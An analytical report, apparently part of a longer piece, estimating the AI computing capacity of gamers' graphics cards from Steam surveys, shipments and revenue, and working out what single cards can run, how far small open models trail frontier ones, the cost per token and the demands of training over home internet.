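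HotHardware's doubts are justified, because cards with at least 16 gigabytes have too small a combined share in the survey's own list. The most common card sold only with 16 gigabytes was the RTX 5070 Ti, at 1.78%, according to Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* (2026). The RTX 5080 had 1.63% and AMD's Radeon RX 9070 XT had 1.40%. A reader's comment under Tyson's *Radeon RX 9070 XT finally appears in Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) lists survey shares of 0.73% for the RTX 4090, 0.66% for the RTX 4080 and 0.64% for the RTX 4080 Super. With the RTX 5090, these seven cards come to about 7% of systems. The RTX 5060 Ti, RTX 4060 Ti and Radeon RX 9060 XT add up to another 5.5%, but each is sold with either 8 or 16 gigabytes. Even if all of those had 16, the total would be under 13%. Rarer and older models would add a few points, leaving the total still far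 below 36%.

A change in Valve's method in early 2026 probably explains much of the gap. PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam hardware survey findings* (2026) reported Valve's admission that Steam had misreported the memory of some graphics cards. Valve fixed that error and also changed Steam to record the graphics processor with the most memory when a computer has several. Steam could therefore record graphics circuits built into the main processor, which borrow the computer's main memory, instead of a gaming card with less memory of its own. Club386 found that the share of systems with 64 gigabytes of graphics memory rose by half a percentage point in July. Those readings almost certainly include borrowed memory, because no gaming card has that much.

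In November the figures reversed, and the share with 16 gigabytes fell by more than nine points to about 17%, while the shares with 8 and 12 gigabytes each rose by roughly eight. The list of cards barely changed. TechPowerUp suspects another reporting bug, which Valve has not confirmed, and Judd also suspects a sampling error or a change in detection.

Even the November tables contradict each other. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026) gives the share of all systems with 12 gigabytes as 20.81%. 2game.info's *Steamの11月の調査でLinuxが4.18% SteamOSは約2.8倍に* (2026) gives 14.35% for Windows computers alone, which make up 93.57% of the total. Both figures could be right only if about 115% of the remaining computers had 12 gigabytes.

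HardverFokusz.hu puts the November share of cards with 24 gigabytes at 2.32%. That is believable, since the RTX 4090 alone had 0.73%, and the RTX 3090 and Radeon RX 7900 XTX also have 24 gigabytes. Adding the RTX 5090 brings the share with 24 gigabytes or more to nearly 3%. The list of cards suggests that between 10% and 15% have 16 gigabytes or more.

### Shipments and revenue

Sales records provide a check on surveys because they don't depend on who responds. Jon Peddie Research, a firm that tracks the graphics industry, counted 34.7 million desktop graphics cards shipped in 2024 and nearly 33 million in the first nine months of 2025. NVIDIA made about 92% of the cards shipped in the third quarter of 2025, which is close to TweakTown's estimate of its share on Steam.

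The surveys and sales records are roughly consistent. Eight desktop models that NVIDIA and AMD introduced in 2025 made up 15% of Steam systems by the middle of 2026. If Steam has 150 million users, that would be about 22 million cards. Manufacturers probably shipped more than twice that many desktop cards of all kinds between January 2025 and July 2026. The totals need not match, because some of those cards were older models, some went to offices and some were still on shelves. But the installed base could be somewhat larger than the Steam figures imply.

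NVIDIA's accounts show that its revenue has shifted from gaming towards data centres. In the financial year that ended in January 2022, it earned $12.5 billion from gaming and $10.6 billion from data centres. In the year that ended in January 2026, it earned about $16 billion from gaming and $194 billion from data centres, about twelve times as much. Gaming revenue still grew by 41% in that last year, but data-centre revenue grew by 68% from a base ten times as large.

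Revenue is only a rough measure of computing power. The data-centre figure includes networking equipment, and the gaming figure is mostly what NVIDIA charges card manufacturers, which is less than the retail price. Gaming cards also offer more arithmetic per dollar. Even so, if a dollar of gaming revenue represented two or three times as much arithmetic as a dollar of data-centre revenue, gamers would have received only about a sixth to a quarter as much new computing capacity that year as data centres did.

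### The shortage of 2026

Gaming cards became more expensive during 2026, mainly because AI companies were competing for the same parts. A few manufacturers make nearly all the world's memory chips, including the graphics memory on gaming cards, the main memory in computers and the high-bandwidth memory on AI chips. When they use more of their production capacity for AI customers, they make less memory for everyone else. TweakTown's *Latest Steam data shows GeForce RTX 50 Series growth* reported that NVIDIA was bringing back the five-year-old RTX 3060 because data centres were taking up capacity for GPUs and GDDR7, the memory most of the newest cards use.

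In the last months of 2025, several RTX 50 models sold near or slightly below their official prices, according to TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 5070 joins the RTX 3060* (2026). By the time Valve published its February survey, the RTX 5070 cost 15% more than its official $549, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia's RTX 5070 seemingly crushes memory shortages to reign supreme* (2026). TweakTown described further increases in several countries in the summer. The RTX 5090 that Faisal found in the autumn was listed at more than $6,200, about three times its launch price, but one seller's asking price doesn't show what most buyers paid.

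Rising shop prices are well documented, and AMD warned customers to expect a difficult second half of the year. Much of the other information comes from unnamed people at card makers and distributors. TechRadar relayed reports that NVIDIA had told its partners it would charge more for memory, and that prices in South Korea could rise by up to 30%. Faisal reported that NVIDIA would cut the supply of gaming chips by 20% to 30% from November 2026 to January 2027. Judd described the cancellation of the RTX 50 Super cards, a planned mid-generation update, only as apparent. NVIDIA has not confirmed any of this, although the reports fit the prices and the company's financial incentives.

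A supply cut of that size would slow growth in the number of cards in use, but would not reduce it. At the shipment rate of late 2025, NVIDIA would sell two to three million fewer desktop cards over the three months, equal to about 2% of the computers on Steam. The memory shortage affects the cards most useful for AI more than others, because each needs more memory. TechRadar expected models with 16 gigabytes or more to be affected most, and the shortage to continue into 2027.

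### Export rules and the driver licence

US export rules limit the cards NVIDIA can sell in China, where a large share of gamers live. According to 2game.info, 23% of Steam's Windows users have the program set to Simplified Chinese. Under the rules, a chip's score is its teraflops multiplied by the number of bits, much as in Epoch AI's newer measure. Since October 2023, a chip that scores 4,800 or more has needed US permission for export to China, even if it was designed for games. The RTX 4090 scores about 5,300, and the RTX 5090, at 419 teraflops and 16 bits, scores about 6,700.

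NVIDIA responded by making slower versions for China. It made the RTX 4090 D by switching off about a tenth of the chip's arithmetic units. The RTX 5090 D of January 2025 kept all its units and ran games at nearly full speed, but NVIDIA limited its AI arithmetic so that it scored about 4,750. In April 2025 the US government extended its controls to chips with high memory bandwidth. That August NVIDIA released a second version of the RTX 5090 D, with 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32 and bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second instead of 1,792.

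In January 2026 the US Commerce Department eased its policy and began to consider licences case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The RTX 5090 is well below both limits, but sellers still need a licence for it. The rules have little effect on the size of a worldwide pool, because the RTX 5080 and every cheaper NVIDIA card score below 4,800. They mostly reduce the number of Chinese homes with a card that can hold a large model.

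The second restriction is in the licence for NVIDIA's GeForce driver, the software a computer needs to use the card. Since late 2017, NVIDIA has barred customers from using the driver in data centres, except for blockchain processing, the work that cryptocurrency networks pay for. The licence doesn't define "data centre" precisely. When the clause drew complaints, NVIDIA said it didn't intend to stop researchers from using a few cards in a laboratory.

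This clause does not stop people from sharing a card in their own home, and it helps them by discouraging companies from buying gaming cards. A company that filled a warehouse with RTX 5090s and rented them out would break the licence, so it is harder to use these cards as cheap competition for NVIDIA's data-centre chips. Without the clause, more of them might go to companies instead of gamers. But a network that grew as Bitcoin did, with members buying machines in bulk, would soon be restricted by the same clause.

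### The installed base in H100-equivalents

The survey can be used to estimate gamers' total computing power in H100 equivalents. Each card model's contribution is the number of Steam users times the card's share times its 16-bit speed, divided by the H100's 990 teraflops. The speeds are dense ones, and those for NVIDIA's cards are for calculations that keep running totals in 32 bits.

The number of Steam users is uncertain. Valve reported 132 million monthly users for 2021, when at most 27.4 million people were online at once. 3DTested puts that peak at more than 36 million for early 2026. If monthly users grew in proportion, there are now about 173 million. The calculation uses 150 million and assumes one computer per user.

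Most shares in the table come from the July 2026 survey. The RTX 5090's share is from April, and the RTX 4090's is the figure posted under Tyson's article in June.

| Card | Share of systems (%) | Cards (millions) | Dense 16-bit teraflops per card | Total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radeon RX 9070 XT | 1.40 | 2.1 | 195 | 414,000 |
| RTX 5070 | 3.62 | 5.4 | 62 | 338,000 |
| RTX 5080 | 1.63 | 2.4 | 113 | 278,000 |
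| RTX 5070 Ti | 1.78 | 2.7 | 88 | 237,000 |
| RTX 4090 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 165 | 183,000 |
| RTX 5060 | 3.03 | 4.5 | 38 | 176,000 |
| RTX 4060 | 3.63 | 5.4 | 30 | 166,000 |
| RTX 3060 | 3.88 | 5.8 | 25 | 150,000 |
| RTX 5090 | 0.41 | 0.6 | 209.5 | 130,000 |
| 20 other recent models | 33.6 | 50 | about 40 | 2,050,000 |
| Allowance for unlisted cards | 19.3 | 29 | 25 | 745,000 |

The total is about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, or 4.3 million with 132 million users and 5.6 million with 173 million. The last row is the weakest part of the estimate. It covers the roughly 39% of systems whose graphics hardware has no individual share here, and assumes that half of them have a card like the RTX 3060 and the rest contribute nothing. The total leaves out people who don't use Steam and counts the five GTX models as zero, which makes it lower. But it also includes about 15 million laptops, which their owners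 are unlikely to leave running at full power all night.

The Radeon RX 9070 XT ranks first in the table, though fewer people own it than most of the other cards listed. NVIDIA halves the speed of its gaming cards when totals are kept in 32 bits, but AMD doesn't do this to the Radeon. Most AI software is written for NVIDIA's chips, so the Radeon's rated speed is harder to use in practice.

For comparison, Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Its later figures show capacity growing 2.6 times in a year, which implies roughly 40 million by late 2026. Gamers' cards would then equal about 12% of that capacity. AI companies would have added about 25 million H100-equivalents that year, or five times the capacity of gamers' cards.

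If all these cards ran AI all day as efficiently as data-centre chips, private owners would supply about 11% of the combined computing power. To supply 25%, they would need about 13 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times what they have.

Gamers' cards compare better with H100s on memory bandwidth, which usually limits how fast a model runs for a single user. The same cards have about as much total bandwidth as 14 million H100s. An RTX 3060 has only about 3% of an H100's arithmetic speed but 11% of its bandwidth. This favours running models at home over pooling cards to train them. The extra bandwidth doesn't help if a model is too big for the card's memory, and most of the total is on cards with 12 gigabytes or less.

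The next table shows how quickly the total falls as the memory requirement rises and when only some owners take part. It counts half of the RTX 5060 Ti, RTX 4060 Ti and Radeon RX 9060 XT cards as having 16 gigabytes. The 3% participation rate is an assumed value for "a few per cent".

| Cards that count | Number (millions) | H100-equivalents | Compared with 40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recent cards | 110 | 4.9 million | 12% |
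| 16 gigabytes or more | 15 | 1.7 million | 4% |
| 24 gigabytes or more | 4 | 0.5 million | 1.3% |
| 16 gigabytes or more, 3% of owners, all day | 0.45 | 50,000 | 0.13% |
| 16 gigabytes or more, 3% of owners, eight hours a day | 0.45 | 17,000 | 0.04% |

Counting only cards with enough memory cuts the total computing capacity by about two-thirds, but the share of owners who take part makes a much bigger difference. Valve claimed in July that 36% of systems have 16 gigabytes or more of graphics memory. If all those systems had cards as fast as the ones on the list, the second row would rise to perhaps six million H100-equivalents. That is more than the total for all cards, which is another sign that the memory table is wrong.

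A network of 450,000 home cards running all day could still do about a seventh as much arithmetic as Meta's planned 350,000 H100s. Payment could attract more owners, but it would have to cover their electricity and compete with what someone else would pay for the card. At the autumn's prices, an owner of an RTX 5090 might earn more by selling it.

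## What one card can run, from benchmarks

A single RTX 5090 can run Qwen3.8 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters that the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026. On a benchmark widely quoted that month, the model scored about as well as a leading closed model from five months earlier. It was much further behind on harder tests that came into use in the autumn, and some users complain that such models get stuck in endless loops and invent facts during long tasks.

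### The two limits on a home card

To run a model at full speed, a card needs VRAM for more than the parameters:

memory = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 + context + overhead

A "4-bit" model takes about 4.5 bits per parameter in practice, so the parameters of a 27-billion-parameter model fill 27 × 4.5 ÷ 8, or 15.2 gigabytes. The software itself needs about 2 gigabytes of overhead. The context is the text the model is working on, including what it has written so far. For every token in the context, the model stores intermediate results, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* (Migdał, 2026) reports that this cache takes 2.3 gigabytes per 32,000 tokens in Qwen3.8 27B. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, which leaves room for about 200,000 tokens of context, the length of a long novel.

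Memory bandwidth limits the speed, and the bytes that the card reads for each token include the cache as well as the parameters:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The RTX 5090 reads 1,792 gigabytes per second. With a short context, it has to read 15.2 gigabytes for each token, so the limit is 1,792 ÷ 15.2, or 118 tokens per second. With 100,000 tokens of context, it also has to read 7.2 gigabytes of cache for each token, and the limit falls to 80 tokens per second.

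Speeds on Apple laptops fit the formula fairly well. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives the actual speed of a 70-billion-parameter model on Apple's M4 Max chip as 8 to 12 tokens per second. Generating each token requires reading about 40 gigabytes, and the chip reads 546 gigabytes per second, so the limit is just under 14 tokens per second.

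Software can raise the speed limit by predicting several tokens ahead. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single read of its parameters, keeping those that match its own output. If it keeps an average of three tokens per read, the limit triples. The checking uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. *ShapeLearn-Lite Held Up. ShapeLearn Did Better* (2026), from ByteShape, a company that makes compressed models, describes two such methods for Qwen3.8 27B. One is built into the model file, and the other needs a separate 1.1-gigabyte draft model.

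Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* tested the model on the RTX 5090 and several other machines and concluded that ample memory can't make up for severe software bottlenecks. Some of the programs it tried couldn't fit the built-in drafting into the available memory. The review also stresses the wait before the first token, while the card processes the whole prompt. A person chatting may barely notice that wait, but an AI agent that reads long files at every step spends much of its time waiting.

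### What quantization costs in quality

Developers usually publish parameters at 16 bits. At that precision, Qwen3.8 27B is a 55-gigabyte file, too big for any gaming card. Quantization shrinks the file by rounding the parameters. A common method divides them into blocks of 32, stores a scale and an offset for each block, and replaces every parameter with the nearest of 16 evenly spaced values. Each parameter then takes 4 bits, and the scales and offsets add about half a bit per parameter, which gives the 4.5 bits above. Many files also keep the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. The 4-bit file that Migdał tested is 17 gigabytes, or about 5 bits per parameter, and it lowers the RTX 5090's speed limit to 105 tokens per second.

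Migdał spent about $3,000 on rented GPUs to measure how much the rounding reduces quality. The tests were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions), IFBench (which checks whether a model follows instructions), and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 programming jobs that a model carries out by typing commands). The 4-bit version matched the original on all three. The 2-bit version, a 10.7-gigabyte file, did noticeably worse on the programming jobs and wrote about a quarter more tokens to solve the same ones. The 1-bit version did no better than random guessing on the science questions.

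With only 89 jobs, chance can move a programming score by nine or ten points, so the test could have missed a modest loss. Other estimates of the loss at 4 bits are also small. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* estimates a loss of one to three points on an index where the model of that time scored 46. ByteShape reports that its own version, at 3.84 bits per parameter, keeps 99.63% of the original's quality, though the company has an interest in the result.

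Some developers now avoid the problem by releasing models in a low-bit format themselves, so that a home user runs exactly the parameters the developer published. OpenAI did so with gpt-oss-120B in 2025. The American company Thinking Machines did so with Inkling 2 Mini in November 2026, using a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026).

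ByteShape's version of Qwen3.8 27B takes up about 13 gigabytes, so a 16-gigabyte card has room for roughly 14,000 tokens of context, which is enough for a conversation but too little for most programming work. The 98,000 tokens Migdał reserved for the programming test need 7 gigabytes of cache, which wouldn't fit beside the 17-gigabyte file on a 24-gigabyte RTX 4090. On the 12-gigabyte cards that are the most common in the Steam survey, even the 2-bit file leaves less memory than the software needs for overhead. Only the 10% to 15% of gamers with larger cards can therefore run the model, and only the 3% with at least 24 gigabytes can run it comfortably.

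### Why mixture-of-experts models are faster but no smaller

Qwen3.8 27B is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The card reads only the chosen experts, so it can generate text much faster. It still has to store all of them, because the next token may need different ones.

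Two models that Alibaba released in 2026 show this tradeoff. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token, while the dense Qwen3.6 27B uses all 27 billion. By the formula, the 35B model's maximum speed on a given card is nine times as high. But it needs 19 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits, compared with 15 for the dense model, and it scored slightly lower on the index in *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (43 versus 46).

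Mixture-of-experts models gain less speed than the formula suggests. gpt-oss-120B uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, about 2.7 gigabytes, so an M4 Max laptop could in principle generate 200 tokens per second, but the article reports 40 to 60. With so little data to read per token, delays that hardly matter with a dense model take up most of the time.

Inkling 2 Mini, which has 26 billion parameters, also uses some of them more than once. It runs 12 of its 24 layers three times for each token, which adds computation without making the file larger. *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, found that the model matched Qwen3.8 27B with about a fifth as many active parameters, even counting the repeated layers three times. Designs like this suit gaming cards well because the cards are short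 on memory.

### How far single-card models trail the frontier

The most careful estimate of the lag is an August 2025 study by Epoch AI. It found that the best open models that fit on one gaming card matched the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

Epoch AI first used a version of the memory formula above to calculate the largest model a card could hold. It assumed 0.54 bytes per parameter, a context of 8,000 tokens and 2 gibibytes of overhead, which gave limits of 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. For each of four benchmarks, it then plotted scores against release dates for the best models under the limit and for the best models of any size, and fitted a straight line to each group. The lag is the average distance between the two lines, in months.

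| Benchmark | What it measures | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a combined score from several tests | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 7.4 |
| LM Arena | people's votes between two models' answers | 12.4 |

In the data, for example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier, in December 2024, when it was one of the best models available.

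The three shorter lags are not independent evidence, because the Intelligence Index included the other two tests. The longest lag comes from the only measure based on human preferences. Epoch AI warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. However, small models' LM Arena scores were rising by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models, which suggested that the gap was closing.

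Two of the study's assumptions are now out of date. It priced the RTX 5090 at under $2,500, but the 2026 shortage has pushed the price above that. It also assumed a KV cache of 6.6 gibibytes for only 8,000 tokens. Epoch AI noted that reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, could need 15 gibibytes. By its formula, that would cut the RTX 5090's limit from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. But Qwen3.8 27B needs only about a twelfth as much cache per token as the study assumed, so long contexts now take up much less of the card's memory.

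### The single-card models of 2026

Single-card models improved quickly in 2026. In May, Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39 on the Intelligence Index and Qwen3.6 27B scored 46, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*. Two years earlier, the best model that a top MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory could run scored 10. Apple did not raise the laptop's maximum memory in that time, so nearly all the gain came from better models. The article describes this as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but the index has no natural zero, so a score of 40 doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 20.

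Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 in August. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows new models closely, noted that this matched GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and was one point below GLM-5.2, an open model with 753 billion parameters. The leaders were not far ahead, as Artificial Analysis (2026) had given Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 59 in July.

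These scores allow a rough estimate of the lag. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on 5 March 2026. Qwen3.8 27B, which scored almost the same as GLM-5.2, came out on 14 August, a little over five months after GPT-5.4. A year earlier, Epoch AI had found a slightly longer lag of 6.3 months on the same index.

Much of the score depends on long reasoning. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3.8 27B gets half as many points on the current index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*. At its highest reasoning setting, it writes about 110,000 tokens per task. An RTX 5090 would need at least 17 minutes to write that much, and longer because generation slows as the context grows.

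In the autumn the same model's score fell to 20 because Artificial Analysis had replaced much of its index with harder tests, mostly long office, programming and research tasks, some with questions it keeps private. Every model lost points, but open models seem to have lost more. According to figures from Willison and Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 59 to 47 between the summer and September versions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model with 1.7 trillion parameters, dropped from 53 to 36. The gap between the two models grew from 6 points to 11.

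Small models also fell further behind large open ones. In August, Qwen3.8 27B scored within a point of open models 28 to 60 times its size. Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* lists it at 20 on the current index, compared with 32 for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, and 46 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model. Inkling 2 Mini also scores 20. On a separate index designed for comparisons over time, Artificial Analysis' *小型开放权重 AI 模型比较(4B-40B)* ranks two newer small models, Alibaba's Qwen4 35B-A3B and Inkling 2 Mini, slightly above Qwen3.8 27B.

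The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure, also gives a longer lag. The hosted version of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, from February 2026, scores 144.9. OpenAI's o3 had reached 147.3 in April 2025, so the small model was at least ten months behind. The small model's score has a wide margin of error, with an interval from 141 to 151.

### Open models in general

Open models as a whole lag closed ones by less time than the models that run on a single card do. Epoch AI found that the most capable open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December, and that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka compared each model with the first closed model on public sale that had reached its score, and notes that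 laboratories may have had private models at that level earlier.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is too large to be of much direct use to a gamer. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1.6 terabytes at 4.5 bits each, enough to fill the memory of fifty RTX 5090s. Large open models still help indirectly, because developers train smaller models on their output.

### Private tests and long tasks

Developers can train their models on questions similar to those in public benchmarks, or on the questions themselves. Private benchmarks are harder to prepare for. Across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026, the best open models were 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Each gap is the time between the first closed model passing a given score and the first open model passing it.

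Some of that difference may have other causes. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid Chinese developers' servers and rent the open models from other companies, whose copies sometimes work less well. OpenAI also had access to part of one private mathematics benchmark, which could have raised the scores of closed models. Still, tuning for public tests probably explains a good part of the difference. There is a hint of this in Migdał's results. Even the damaged 2-bit version of Qwen3.8 27B, an 11-gigabyte file, scored about as well on Terminal-Bench 2.1 as Claude Opus 4.7, one of the best models of April 2026. It is unlikely to be as good at programming.

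Some users report a wide gap in practice. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, describes running Qwen 3.6 at a small software company on an RTX PRO 6000, the 96-gigabyte workstation card. Qwen3.6 27B scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, against 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Ellis notes that the test covers only Python projects, while the company writes a different kind of software in another language. The model sometimes repeated itself endlessly or made things up, especially when quantized to fit a gaming card, and Ellis would not let it work unsupervised. Even so, the card paid for itself within two or three months.

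Ellis's complaint about quantization conflicts with Migdał's finding that 4-bit quantization caused no measurable loss, but both could be right. Ellis used an older model and doesn't describe a controlled comparison. Still, a fault that appears once in a long working day might not show up in 89 test jobs.

The newer model has more satisfied users. TerminalBytes' *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026) describes ten days of using it on a Mac Studio to summarise news and to rename and file scanned documents, and calls it the first local model trustworthy enough to do such chores unsupervised. These jobs are short and repetitive, and a mistake in them does little harm, so the report doesn't contradict Ellis.

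Defenders of open models have replied to the criticism about long tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from METR, an organisation that measures the tasks AI models can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Mozilla estimated that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones, and that they are improving faster. It concludes that either kind is good enough for tasks under eight hours. But the measure counts a length as reached when a model succeeds half the time, which is far too unreliable for unsupervised work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that any fixed set of benchmarks misleads because each belongs to a particular period. They judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can now do much of the paid programming work that made Anthropic rich.

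Both replies are reasonable, but they concern models too large for any gaming card. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and would need over 420 gigabytes at 4.5 bits per parameter. If the ratio between the lags on private and public tests is the same for single-card models as for open models in general, Qwen3.8 27B's five-month lag becomes nine or ten months, close to the Epoch Capabilities Index estimate for its smaller relative. Six months to a year is a fair estimate of the lag for questions and short tasks. The lag is probably greater for long unsupervised work, though nobody has measured it well for models of this size.

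### A large model with one small card

If memory is the main limit, adding ordinary system memory should let a modest card run a much larger model. *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090*, published by the company Axel Labs in December 2026, describes running a 510-gigabyte mixture-of-experts model on a server with one active RTX 4090. The card held about 23 gibibytes, and 468 gibibytes of system memory held most of the rest. The machine generated 6,862 tokens at 79 tokens per second in a filmed run, and averaged 43 tokens per second on 18 shorter requests.

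This speed required very little of the card's arithmetic capacity. According to Artificial Analysis, the model uses 16 billion parameters per token. That takes about 32 billion operations, so 79 tokens per second needs 2.5 teraflops, or 1.5% of the RTX 4090's rating. Reading the parameters from memory is much more demanding. Artificial Analysis lists 552 billion parameters in total and Axel Labs lists 748 billion, so the size of each parameter is uncertain, but the active ones probably take up between 11 and 15 gigabytes. The card's slot carries at most 32 gigabytes per second, enough for two or three tokens per second. The main processor must therefore have done much of the work, reading parameters from system memory at up to 460 gigabytes per second. That would allow 31 to 42 tokens per second. To reach 79, the software must also have kept the most used parameters on the card, drafted tokens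 ahead, or both.

Axel Labs ran the demonstration itself and is developing a private AI machine to sell, but it published the prompt, the output and the timings. It also reported a less flattering test, in which the model took 197 seconds to read a 128,000-token log before it began to answer. An agent that had to read new material at that pace all day would be slow to use.

Few gamers could copy the set-up. The machine had a 64-core server processor and about eight times the 64 gigabytes of system memory in Tom's Hardware's test computer, at a time when memory was scarce and expensive. Those who could copy it would get a clearly better model, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 33 on the current index and Qwen3.8 27B scores 20. A buyer who wants good AI at home would do better to spend on memory than on a faster graphics chip.

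Apple's Mac Studio and MacBook Pro, NVIDIA's DGX Spark and AMD's Ryzen AI Halo are small machines built on that principle. In each, the main processor and the graphics circuits share one large pool of memory, which is slower than a gaming card's memory but several times as big. The table applies the speed formula to the 17-gigabyte Qwen3.8 27B file and to gpt-oss-120B, which takes up 63 gigabytes but reads only about 2.7 gigabytes per token.

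| Machine | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Limit for Qwen3.8 27B (tokens/s) | Limit for gpt-oss-120B (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32 | 1,792 | 105 | does not fit |
| RTX 4090 | 24 | 1,008 | 59 | does not fit |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max | 128 | 614 | 36 | 230 |
| DGX Spark | 128 | 273 | 16 | 100 |

Gaming cards are best for dense models that fit in their memory, while shared-memory machines are better suited to large mixture-of-experts models. If developers continue to favour mixture-of-experts models, people who want AI at home may increasingly buy shared-memory machines instead of gaming computers. Individuals would still own the hardware, but the number of gaming cards would matter less.

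### Why data centres produce tokens more cheaply

The main reason is batching, the practice of answering many users with each reading of the parameters. At 8 bits, Qwen3.8 27B fills 27 of an H100's 80 gigabytes. After 2 gigabytes of overhead, there is room for the caches of 88 conversations of 8,000 tokens each. The chip reads the parameters and all 88 caches, about 78 gigabytes, once for every round of tokens, and it can do this 42 times a second. Each user gets 42 tokens per second, and the chip produces 3,700 in all, compared with about 120 if it had one user. The caches set the limit because users share the parameters but each needs a separate cache. With conversations of 32,000 tokens, only 22 would fit, and the total would fall to about 900 tokens per second.

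The next table converts these speeds into costs per million tokens. It uses the RTX 5090's launch price, $26,000 for the H100, electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and a four-year lifespan. It excludes cooling and the rest of the computer, and every speed is the theoretical limit.

| Use | Tokens per second | Electricity per million tokens | Share of chip's price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
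| RTX 5090, one user, one hour a day | 102 | $0.23 | $3.73 |
| RTX 5090, one user, all day | 102 | $0.23 | $0.16 |
| H100, 88 users, all day | 3,700 | $0.01 | $0.06 |

The H100 uses about a thirtieth as much electricity per token as a consumer card. Idle time makes a bigger difference to the cost per token, because the price of a card used for one hour a day is spread over very few tokens. A gamer could batch requests too, by running many agents at once. Serving strangers would also keep the card busy, but that requires a network.

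Running a model at home looks cheap to someone who already owns the card for games and can ignore its price. Hosting companies charge $3 per million output tokens for Qwen3.8 27B, 13 times the cost of the electricity to generate them at home. They also charge for input, which adds up because an agent sends its growing context again at every step. Artificial Analysis paid an average of $3.53 per task to test the hosted model. Generating the 110,000 output tokens for such a task on an RTX 5090 would use about 3 cents of electricity, and the card can keep the earlier context in memory instead of processing it again.

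But a home user could instead choose OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which scores 28 on the same index and costs 15 cents per task, according to Artificial Analysis. Running the weaker Qwen3.8 27B at home saves about 12 cents a task by comparison. A person who bought an RTX 5090 at its launch price for this purpose would have to complete nearly 17,000 tasks to recover the money, or about seven months of non-stop work. Few people will run models at home to save money, but those with confidential data or a dislike of subscriptions may still have good reason to do so, as some of Ellis's customers do.

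## What training over home internet requires, by calculation

Training a model of 8 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens would take one RTX 5090 about nine years. A hundred RTX 5090s in separate homes would still need about eight years if they shared their results in the simplest way, because they would spend nearly all the time sending data. Both figures are calculated from the card's ratings and the speed of a typical home connection. The model is small, less than a third the size of the Qwen model that the same card can run.

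### How much arithmetic the model needs

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token is usually written C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (2026), about a family of Arabic language models, describes using it to work out a training budget in advance. Running a token through the model takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. The computer then works backwards through the layers to find each parameter's gradient, a number that shows which way to change the parameter and how strongly. This backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic, or four operations per parameter. For the example:

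6 × (8 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^11) = 2.4 × 10^22 operations

NVIDIA rates the RTX 5090 at 209.5 teraflops for 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that rate, the card does 84 trillion operations a second and would finish training in 286 million seconds, or nine years. The H100's dense speed is half the 1,979 teraflops that NVIDIA advertises, and at 40% of that dense speed it would take 1.9 years.

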